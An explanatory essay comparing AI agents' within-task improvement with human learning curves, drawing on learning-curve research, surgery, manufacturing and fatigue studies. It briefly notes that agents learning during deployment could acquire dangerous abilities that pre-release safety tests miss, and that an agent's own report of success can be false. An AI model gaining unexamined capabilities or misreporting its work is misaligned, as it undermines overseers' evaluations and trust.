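# Do AI agents improve within a task the way human workers learn on the job?

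## What improving on the job means for an agent and for a person

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and analyse data. A person doing any of these jobs normally gets better with experience. New employees learn where things are and which mistakes to avoid, and after some months they need less checking than in their first week. An agent's average test score measures how capable it is, but does not establish whether it improves in a comparable way.

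The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the economic side of the question in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools out of language models and rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. He kept hiring people for the work because they learned his preferences over time and the models did not. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that this was a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. A year later the research group Epoch AI, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), still listed it among the biggest open questions about AI. Epoch AI also raised the safety concern that if an agent can learn new skills at work, a developer who tests it before release may miss dangerous abilities it acquires afterwards.

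### Agents, runs and fixed weights

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and produces text, which may include a command, such as one to open a file, run a test or look up a customer. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads all of the text and produces the next command. One turn of the loop is called a step, and one attempt at a task from start to finish is called a run. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, instructions and any memory files, is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. An agent's scores can therefore rise because an engineer rewrote the harness, even if the model hasn't changed.

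A model's context window is the text it can read at once, including the history of the run so far. The window has a fixed maximum size, but models recall information less accurately as it fills, well before it reaches that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this decline "context rot". Long runs overflow the window. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, in which the model summarises the history and starts again from the summary, or by having the model write notes to a file and read them back later. Both methods lose detail. Patel complained that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

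A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any given text. They normally stay fixed in a deployed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy; conversations with users don't change the weights, and improvements come later in new versions. Developers work this way because further training is expensive and can overwrite what the model has already learned, including how to refuse harmful requests. It would also make the safety tests out of date, since they describe the model as it was when tested.

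When an agent's weights are fixed, whatever it learns at work has to be in the text it reads. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up a library of skills, lists the prompt, the context and stored memory as the only places from which adaptation can come. Fixed weights are current practice, but laboratories can depart from it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares letting a small model's weights change as it works through a series of tasks with keeping earlier attempts in its context. Most working agents have only the second option, and a new session starts blank unless the harness supplies something from the old one, such as notes in a memory file. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows a comparison from Anthropic, likening this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the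 shift before.

### Four time scales

An agent can get better within a single run. It reads the error message from a failed test, tries something else, and by the fortieth step has much more information about the program in its context than it did at the start. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls this "intra-test-time" change. The human parallel is spending an afternoon, or a few days, on one assignment. Patel noticed this kind of improvement in 2025 when writing essays with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but they became useful once its context included a few paragraphs Patel had rewritten, and the improvement was lost when the session closed.

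Repeated attempts at one task resemble rehearsal, or a worker performing the same operation on every item that comes down the line. For an agent without memory there is no rehearsal effect to find, because every run begins from the same weights and the same instructions, and differs from the others only by chance. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave agents 97 simulated banking-service tasks, four times each. Success stayed flat from one attempt to the next when the agent kept nothing, and rose when it could consult lessons stored after its earlier attempts. (The three work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.)

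Carrying lessons over to *different* tasks is harder, since a note about one customer's problem has to help with another's. It is also closest to what an employer means by experience. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a separate kind of improvement, in which an agent consolidates what it learned in one task and transfers it to later ones. To measure this, Mirtaheri and colleagues scored the agent on each new task before it could learn anything from that task, so any advantage over an agent with no history had to come from earlier tasks.

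Finally, developers release new models, which usually make fewer mistakes than the old ones. For an employer, this is like replacing a member of staff with a better-trained recruit. A customer who sees only that "the AI" has improved since last year can mistake the developer's progress for learning on the job. In the Epoch AI study, agents played a complex board game up to thirty times in a row, with encouragement to take notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but they did so from the first game, and Epoch AI saw no sign that the newer models gained more from playing.

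Clock time is a poor basis for comparing an agent's run with a person's time in a job, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The longest agent tests last hours or days, while the median American employee in January 2024 had been with the same employer for 3.9 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024*. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of 134 unusually long tasks, gives agents at least twelve hours on each. The recorded human effort on these tasks averages 57.2 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Even by this more generous measure, a run corresponds to the very beginning of a job. The economist Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved a great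 deal in their first few months and not noticeably after six months. A flat result in an agent run is therefore weak evidence of what a longer trial would show.

Human time, the time a skilled person needs for the same work, is a better common unit than elapsed time, and the number of attempts with feedback is often better still. Epoch AI's thirty games would take a person between 60 and 120 hours, which is a fair amount of practice. METR compares its agents with a new hire or a freelance contractor who has little background on the project, so an agent that matches its human times has matched someone new to the work. Many short jobs also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A person might well be quicker and more accurate by the last problem, but that improvement would come from repetition and wouldn't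 show how errors develop within a single long project.

### How to count errors, and how the counts mislead

The *error rate per step* is the share of steps that go wrong. It is hard to compare between the start and end of a run because the steps of a real task differ in kind. If an agent begins by reading files and ends by joining several pieces of code together, its errors may increase towards the end because the last steps are harder. Some errors also do no harm. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat an operation without checking whether it had already gone through. This is a mistake, but the task can still succeed if the application refuses the duplicate or the repeat changes nothing.

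The *error rate per task* is the share of tasks that end in failure. It is closer to what an employer cares about, but it doesn't show where in the task things went wrong. It also rises with the length of the task, even when the agent is no more careless at the end than at the beginning, because a longer task has more chances to fail. Nor does an average rate show how failures are spread across tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. Measuring the rate also requires deciding what counts as failure, and the agent's own report is a poor guide. In Anthropic's example, an AI travel agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

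The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. It should fall if an agent improves during a task. But it can also fall without any improvement, because tasks that fail drop out and change the mix of those that remain. Suppose that half of a set of tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half a 1% risk, and that neither risk ever changes. At the first step the average hazard is 5.5%. After twenty steps most of the difficult tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%. The agent seems to have improved, but the average fell only because the hard tasks dropped out. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this is a serious obstacle to inferring improvement from published results on agents. The same illusion arises in groups of people of mixed ability.

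A *survival curve* plots the share of attempts that have not yet failed against the distance covered. It can only go down, so a decline alone is no evidence of deterioration. The relevant measure is the proportion of the remaining attempts that fail over each stretch. When the hazard is constant, that proportion is constant too, and the curve has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this model for METR's data. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. However, it comes from a curve across many separate tasks of different lengths, rather than from tracking attempts through a single task.

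When an agent can submit several versions of open-ended work and receive a score for each, researchers often report the *best-so-far score*, the highest reached up to a given moment. *EdgeBench* fits its curves of agents' progress to this score. The measure suits a user who will keep only the best version. It is weak evidence of learning, because it cannot fall and luck alone will push it up. If an agent's attempts score at random anywhere between 0 and 100, each attempt averages 50, but the best of ten averages about 91. The popular measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has the same property. An agent that succeeds half the time and learns nothing still has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three tries.

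### A task of 100 steps

A trend in the hazard, the risk of failure at each step, would change the chance of finishing a task. If the risk stays at 1% throughout a 100-step task where any error is fatal, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose the risk falls by a fifth each time the number of steps doubles, to 0.8% at step 2, 0.64% at step 4, and so on. Researchers who study industrial learning curves use this pattern for human practice. The risk at step *n* is 1% × *n*^*b*, with *b* about −0.32, and the chance of finishing is the product of (1 − risk) over all hundred steps. In the opposite case, *b* is +0.32 and the risk grows by a quarter with each doubling.

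| Risk of failure per step | At step 1 | At step 100 | No error after 50 steps | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth per doubling | 1% | 0.23% | 82% | 72% |
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 61% | 37% |
| Rises by a quarter per doubling | 1% | 4.4% | 25% | 3% |

The three agents are indistinguishable at the first step and would score about the same on a test of very short tasks. Over a hundred steps, one is usable for some purposes and another is useless.

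These results depend heavily on the assumption that every error is fatal. If the agent with the constant 1% risk noticed and repaired half of its errors in time, it would finish about 61% of the time instead of 37%, with no change in its error rate during the task. An agent that completes 72% of such tasks may be improving as it goes, or it may have a constant risk of about 0.33% per step, so the success rate alone is not enough to tell whether it improves.

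## How human error rates fall with experience

In the 100-step example, the risk that fell by a fifth with each doubling followed a learning curve, the standard description of how people and factories improve with practice. Its usual form is

*y*(*n*) = *a* · *n*^(−*b*)

where *n* counts the units of work completed, *y*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th unit (or the time it takes, or the chance of an error in it), *a* is the value for the first unit, and *b* sets how fast the value falls. A unit may be an aircraft, a surgical operation or a customer's call. Most of what researchers know about human improvement therefore concerns repetition. An operation that lasts four hours is a single unit, and a curve of a surgeon's career leaves open whether the surgeon makes fewer mistakes in the fourth hour than in the first.

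### Progress per doubling

Doubling experience multiplies the result by 2^(−*b*), whatever the starting amount. When *b* is about 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so each doubling reduces the result by 20%. An exponent of minus one-third gives almost the same reduction, 20.6%. This is why *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND study of aircraft manufacture, uses two names for the curve, the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve".

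Suppose a clerk has a 10% chance of making a mistake on the first form of a new kind. Small differences in *b* matter a good deal later on:

| Fall per doubling | *b* | Error rate, 1st form | 100th form | 1,000th form | Experience needed to halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 10% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 96 times as much |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 8.6 times as much |
| 30% | 0.51 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.8 times as much |

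For someone who works at a steady pace, the second week brings the same percentage improvement as the entire second year, because each doubles the person's experience. An employer can therefore see a recruit improve almost daily and notice no change in a veteran, even though both are on the same learning curve.

### From aircraft factories to individual practice

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the curve in 1936 after plotting labour costs against the number of aircraft produced. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points out that his figures were cumulative averages, meaning the average labour cost of all aircraft built so far rather than the cost of the latest one. A running average of errors lags behind current performance in the same way. If the average falls as *n*^(−*b*), the total grows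 as *n*^(1−*b*), and the latest unit costs about (1 − *b*) times the average. When the average follows an 80% curve, the first hundred aircraft cost on average 23% as much as the first one, but the hundredth costs about 15% as much.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call this relationship a learning curve. Learning curves for individuals dated from the beginning of the twentieth century, and Wright's data described a whole factory. He attributed the relationship partly to workers' growing proficiency, but also to longer production runs, which spread the cost of set-up work over more aircraft, and to better tooling, which allowed less skilled people to do the job.

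His curve is also only a correlation. A factory's costs can follow an 80% curve exactly without any learning. If its cumulative output happens to double every year, and better machines from outside suppliers cut its costs by 20% every year, its costs will fall by 20% per doubling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer write that governments have often taken the correlation for cause and effect, and have subsidised young industries in the hope that producing more would lower their costs.

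Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom applied Wright's formula to individual practice in 1981. They took 15 data sets on skills ranging from simple movements to problem solving and averaged the participants' performance in each. They then fitted a power law, which has the same form as Wright's formula, and an exponential curve, which falls by a constant proportion with every trial. The power law fitted better in all 15 cases, and psychologists came to regard it as a law of behaviour.

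Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, proposed that people learn by "chunking", or storing familiar combinations as single units. They tested this in a computer model of a task with 1,023 possible patterns, the number that ten lights can make if at least one is on. A learner stores a particular pair of lights early because it comes up often, whereas a particular pattern of all ten comes up about once in a thousand trials. Larger chunks save more time when they apply, but chances to learn and use them are rare, so progress slows.

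### Power law or exponential?

Researchers usually add a floor to both curves, since no amount of practice reduces a response time to nothing:

- Power law: floor + *a* · *n*^(−*b*)
- Exponential: floor + *a* · *e*^(−*rn*)

On an exponential curve, each trial achieves the same share of the improvement still possible, about 10% if *r* is 0.1. On a power curve, the share is roughly *b*/*n*, so it shrinks with practice. If *b* is 0.32, the tenth trial achieves about 3% of the remaining improvement and the hundredth about 0.3%. An exponential therefore implies that gains shrink only because less improvement remains, while a power law implies that the ability to learn also declines.

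Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued in *The Power Law Repealed* that Newell and Rosenbloom's power law result came from averaging data across people. They fitted curves to each participant separately in 17 data sets, covering tasks such as memory search, mental arithmetic and counting, and found that an exponential curve described most participants better than a power law. People learn at different speeds, and the average of fast and slow exponentials can look like a power law.

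Two learners are enough to produce the effect. Both start with an error rate of 16%, which falls exponentially towards zero. The fast learner's error rate halves with every practice session, while the slow learner's halves every 16 sessions.

| After session | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average | Fall in average since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 15.3% | 11.7% | |
| 2 | 4.0% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 20% |
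| 4 | 1.0% | 13.5% | 7.2% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 21% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 30% |

Up to the eighth session, the average falls by 20% to 23% per doubling, which is very nearly Wright's curve. Neither learner is on such a curve. Early on, both contribute to the improvement in the average. By the eighth session the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and only the slow one is still pulling the average down. Anyone who fitted a power law to the first eight sessions and extended it would predict an average error rate of 2.8% after 64 sessions. The true figure would be 0.5%. (Mixing easy and hard tasks can distort an average in a similar way, even if every worker is identical.)

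The exponential might have fitted better in Heathcote and his colleagues' analysis only because it is the more flexible curve, or because many people improve slowly at first, which a power law's steep start fits poorly. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same 17 data sets with a method that penalises flexibility, and allowed both curves to begin with a delay. An exponential form, usually with a delay, fitted best in 15 of the 17, and the plain power law fitted best in none. The two exceptions both involved mental arithmetic, and one of them was close to a tie.

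The power law also produced strange estimates at the ends of the curve. For one participant learning a sequence of key presses, it put the typical response time at 15.9 seconds on the first trial and 0.11 seconds after long practice, which is too fast for anyone to enter a complex sequence. The exponential put them at 6.3 seconds and 1.7 seconds.

The exponential is better supported for individuals, and the familiar "20% per doubling" is best read as a summary of group data over a limited range. However, Evans and colleagues used response times from correct answers only, so their results describe how people get faster. Error rates may follow a different curve.

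### Errors and output at work

Surgery offers some of the most direct evidence on errors, because the outcome matters and hospitals record it. Vickers and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 men who had their prostates removed to treat cancer, by 72 surgeons at four American medical centres. They counted how many of these operations each surgeon had already done, and adjusted for the severity of each patient's disease. The chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9% for a patient whose surgeon had done ten earlier operations and 10.7% for one whose surgeon had done 250, with little further improvement after that. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy* calculates that, if the whole difference is due to learning, about one additional patient in 14 had a recurrence because of the surgeon's inexperience.

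Going from 10 operations to 250 takes 4.6 doublings, so recurrence fell by about 10% per doubling, half the rate of Wright's curve. But recurrence is an imperfect measure of surgical errors, since some cancers have already spread before the operation. The same group later looked at patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* reports cure rates close to 100% for these patients when the most experienced surgeons operated. The group took this to mean that recurrences in such patients come mainly from surgical technique. If so, the rate of avoidable recurrences fell much faster than 10% per doubling.

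Other studies measure output, which reflects both speed and errors to the extent that workers have to fix their mistakes. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) used an American company's records of how many car windshields each installer fitted. After eight months, installers were 53% more productive than when they started, so the average windshield took about a third less time. After a year, they were 82% more productive than at the start. This is a large gain for a manual job that one person does largely alone, and it came quickly compared with the 250 operations that surgeons needed, which for many of them is several years' work.

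In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant in stages. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore. It raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined a little. But workers with two months in the job and access to the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months and no access. This suggests that a system can extract from other workers' conversations much of what people learn in their first six months in this job.

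*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) provides the best evidence on defects in manufacturing. It uses a major car maker's records of defects found at hundreds of points along one assembly line, covering nearly 200,000 cars over a production year. The average number of defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. Over the whole period, it fell by a little under a fifth with each doubling of cumulative output, close to the rate Wright found for aircraft costs three-quarters of a century earlier.

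### What does the improving

People can correct only the mistakes they find out about. In the car plant, inspectors recorded defects as the cars came down the line, so a worker or manager could trace a fault to its source within hours. A cancer surgeon may wait years to learn that an operation failed, and even then can't be sure that technique was the reason. Slow feedback may partly explain why surgeons' learning curve is so long, though the variety of patients could explain it just as well.

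With practice, people also memorize specific cases. In one experiment that Evans and colleagues discuss, the psychologist Rickard asked people to check sums such as F + 9 = O, where the answer is the ninth letter after F. Beginners counted through the alphabet, but after enough repetitions they remembered the answer and stopped counting. In 71% of the practice records, responses changed abruptly from slow to fast, though in many cases people occasionally went back to counting afterwards. These jumps would look like gradual progress if averaged over many people and sums.

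A better method can matter more than greater fluency with the old one, and experience with the old one can get in the way. Surgeons can remove a prostate through an open incision or laparoscopically, with instruments passed through small cuts. The purpose and anatomy are the same, but Vickers and colleagues found that surgeons who had previously done the open operation had worse results with the laparoscopic one than surgeons who had not. Their patients' recurrence rate was 12.3 percentage points higher, according to the review *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*.

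Some apparent learning is the result of investment. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) note that companies spend heavily at the start of a new process on training, extra engineers and getting equipment to work properly. The benefits last, and they arrive when workers have the most to learn, so on a curve of output against experience they all look like the result of experience.

Selection can also make the error rate fall, just as an agent's average hazard falls when the hard tasks drop out. If error-prone recruits leave or lose their jobs sooner than careful ones, staff with a year's experience will make fewer errors than new staff even if nobody has improved.

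The comparison between experienced and inexperienced surgeons is open to the same doubt. Surgeons who get poor results may receive fewer referrals and never reach 250 operations. Researchers can address this by following each worker over time and comparing later performance with earlier performance. This removes fixed differences between people, but it can't separate a worker's learning from improvements in equipment or technique that reached everyone during the same years. To separate the two, researchers need people who reach the same level of experience at different dates.

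### Individual and organisational learning

Individuals and organisations improve by very different amounts. Jovanovic puts the gains at from a few percent in some solo activities to a factor of ten in group activities such as assembling airframes. Workers' individual learning doesn't fully explain a factory's gains, because a plant can keep improving for years after its workers have each reached their limit. The production workers Weiss studied stopped improving noticeably after six months, and he concluded that their individual learning did not account for the gains companies make as cumulative output grows.

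Levitt and colleagues could test this more directly, because the car plant began production with one shift of workers and added a second some weeks later. The second shift started at about the defect rate that the first had reached by then. If the knowledge and skill had belonged only to the first shift's workers, the second should have started with the high defect rates of the plant's opening days. Training alongside the first shift no doubt helped. But defects also tended to occur at the same stations on both shifts, which suggests that they depended more on the design of each job and its equipment than on the worker's skill.

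Workers were still essential to the improvement. They noticed when a part fitted badly or a tool was hard to reach, and the plant then changed the part, the tool or the instructions. Levitt and colleagues describe them as a "learning conduit" and conclude that most of the knowledge ended up in the plant's equipment and procedures, where whoever worked there next could use it, rather than staying with the workers.

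The car plant would have kept most of its gains even if its workers had been replaced, which weakens the argument that an AI model whose weights never change cannot improve at a job. An agent's harness and memory files could in principle do what the plant's procedures did, as long as a person or the agent itself finds the faults and records the right corrections. The windshield installers are a less encouraging comparison. Their work changed little from one car to the next, and much of their improvement was presumably in their own speed and judgement, which a manual would not have taught.

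The customer-support study contains evidence of both kinds of learning. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best workers, so it passed some workers' experience on to others. The assistant sometimes failed, which let Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond see how people performed without it. Workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before it arrived, because they had picked up some of its suggestions, and the advantage was greater for those who had used it longer.

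## When human workers forget, plateau or tire

The learning-curve formula can only predict improvement, because it measures experience by the number of units completed, which never falls. But factories and workers sometimes get worse, over months or within an afternoon. Whether an agent's flat error rate looks good or bad therefore depends on which period of human work it is compared with.

### How fast experience loses value

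Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, looked for forgetting in the records of wartime shipyards. They replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that loses a fixed share of its value every month:

*E*(*t*) = *δ* · *E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

Here *E* is the firm's experience in month *t*, *q* is the number of units it built the month before, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, nothing fades and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. Argote and her colleagues concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly and cumulative output significantly overstates how much of it lasts.

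Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) applies the same formula to the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner whose sales rose and fell with the airline business. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, with annual output ranging from four to 42. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as much as the first. A standard learning curve fits the aircraft up to that point very well, with labour falling by 30% each time the number built doubled. After that the hours rose again, reaching a new peak at the 181st aircraft, in 1980.

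Benkard estimated *δ* at 0.96, so about 61% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end. Argote and her colleagues had estimated a much faster loss. By Benkard's figures, a factory that built nothing for six months would need about 17% more labour for its next aircraft. Even with steady production of 20 aircraft a year, experience levels off at the equivalent of about 42 aircraft, because the factory then loses as much each month as it gains. A plateau can therefore occur while learning continues, if forgetting offsets it.

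Lockheed may have lost experience without any individual worker forgetting anything. The company laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract also let senior workers claim vacancies, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. When Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft, only about 70% of the experience with the old version carried over, and the first aircraft of the new type took about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have.

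Unlike the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, Lockheed kept its knowledge mainly in its workers, according to Benkard, and lost it when they left. An agent without memory files is a more extreme case, since it loses everything it has learned when each run ends.

The evidence from shipyards is weaker than it once seemed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reconstructed American wartime shipbuilding data from National Archives records and found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had reported. Some of the learning is also in doubt. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that output per worker at one of the largest yards rose as the yard invested in equipment and as its ships became more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. When a yard works faster but less carefully, its labour per ship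 falls while its error rate rises. Benkard's figures also measure labour, so they show that experience can fade but not how many extra mistakes result.

### When experience doesn't improve judgement

Production workers and surgeons improve for a while before they level off, but in some occupations experience seems to bring hardly any improvement. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out which ones in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions within seconds, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting how intuition goes wrong.

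They agreed on two conditions. The work must be regular enough that the signs a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have a real chance to learn those connections, which requires long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that the medical literature had not yet described. Choosing individual shares fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experts who made long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. People can still learn when outcomes are somewhat uncertain. Poker players often lose after playing a hand well,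 but they can improve because good play wins more often over time.

Feedback can be quick and clear but still misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his predictions come true. More practice would only have made him more confident.

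The same person can also improve at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors may be good at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical of professional work. They add that people judge the limits of their own skill poorly, so a worker's confidence is not good evidence of improvement.

These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that the political forecasters' failure was not obvious before someone tested them, and they infer that the task was impossible largely from that failure. Still, Larrick and Feiler's later review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

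Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 published evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. Only two found lasting improvement, although Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, where one might expect doctors to get better with experience.

| Performance with more years in practice | Evaluations |
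|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, no difference on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No difference | 13 |
| Better on some measures, no difference on others | 1 |
| Better on every measure | 1 |

The pattern is clearest for knowledge, where all 12 evaluations found that more experienced doctors did worse. It is weaker for patient outcomes, where three of the seven evaluations found no difference. The strongest of the seven covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, although the margin of error was wide.

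This doesn't establish that individual doctors deteriorate, because the evaluations mostly compare older doctors with younger ones, who trained at a different time. Choudhry and his colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their methods in training and don't update them regularly. If so, a doctor could work as well as 20 years ago and still score worse because standards of care have changed. Many of the evaluations also measured whether doctors followed current guidelines, which may miss the value of experience in complicated cases. Researchers who found no effect of age may not have reported that result.

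Years in practice are a cruder measure of experience than the number of operations, which Vickers and colleagues counted for each surgeon. They also begin after medical school, when some of the fastest learning is already over. In one of the two evaluations that found a rise and then a fall, doctors gave the most appropriate care when they had been in practice for six to 15 years.

More recent research points in the same direction. In *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, doctors under 35 scored better than older ones. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* found that older doctors were worse at judging research summaries. Both studies share the main weakness of the earlier research, which is that they compared doctors of different ages instead of following the same doctors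 over time.

### Errors in the course of a shift

Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

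*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In two of them, people detected roughly 70% of the signals at first and little more than half after 80 to 120 minutes. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to pay attention made no difference.

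Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from everything else, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. Someone who demands stronger evidence misses more signals but raises fewer false alarms, so their total errors could rise or fall.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which nothing serious depended on the result. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four studies of real work. They added a much larger one, of 360 experts who had examined breast scans from more than a million women in England. The experts worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked.

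The share of cancers the experts detected did not fall, even after they had read 200 women's scans without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became less common, and the share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. The average time the experts spent on each woman's scans also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

The order of the cases, such as easier ones coming at the end of a session, probably did not cause this trend. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts examined the same batch of scans in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on.

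This apparent improvement within a session may not be learning. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to call women back, while their ability to recognise cancer stayed the same. The call-back rate rose part of the way back after breaks of 20 minutes or more, which supports this explanation because a skill would not normally fade that quickly. An earlier Norwegian study of breast screening found a similar drop in false alarms and a small drop in cancers detected, as one would expect if reluctance to call women back sometimes leads to missed cancers.

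Hospital hygiene records provide clearer evidence that workers' performance declines during a shift. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 13.7 million occasions on which 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. The share of occasions on which they did so fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. A summary of the paper by a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, 2015) gives the averages as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last.

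The decline was steeper when work was more intense and when people had already worked long hours that week. Longer breaks between shifts improved compliance afterwards, which suggests that fatigue was at least partly the cause. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* also reports an effect of intensity. In its separate set of 42,349 observations, compliance was stable until staff had nearly 30 occasions an hour to clean their hands, and then fell.

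The nurses who failed to wash their hands in Dai and colleagues' study still knew how to do it, whereas a new surgeon's errors often come from not yet knowing how to do the operation well. Practice can reduce the surgeon's errors over months, while tiredness can make people skip familiar steps more often within hours. The breast-screening experts, who controlled their own pace, show that long hours of careful work don't always lead to more mistakes.

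### Choosing a human benchmark

Suppose a new clerk makes mistakes on 10% of forms on the first morning. The error rate falls by 20% each time the number of days worked doubles, but it also rises by 15% from morning to evening each day. Missed hand-cleaning increases by roughly the same proportion over a shift.

| Day | Morning error rate | Evening error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.5% |
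| 2 | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The clerk makes more errors as each day goes on, but the morning error rate halves in just over a week. Someone who watched for only one day would conclude that the clerk gets worse with time on the job. An agent with a constant error rate of 8% would make fewer errors than the clerk throughout the first day, but by the fourth day it would make more errors than the clerk does even when tired in the evening.

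Human errors therefore don't follow a single trend that an agent's errors within a task can be compared with. For a task that would take a person six hours, the natural comparison is one working day, when human errors may rise, fall or stay level depending on the work and the breaks. Someone doing a typical 57-hour task from *EdgeBench* would sleep several times before finishing and have more than a week to learn from mistakes.

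## Success rates against task length

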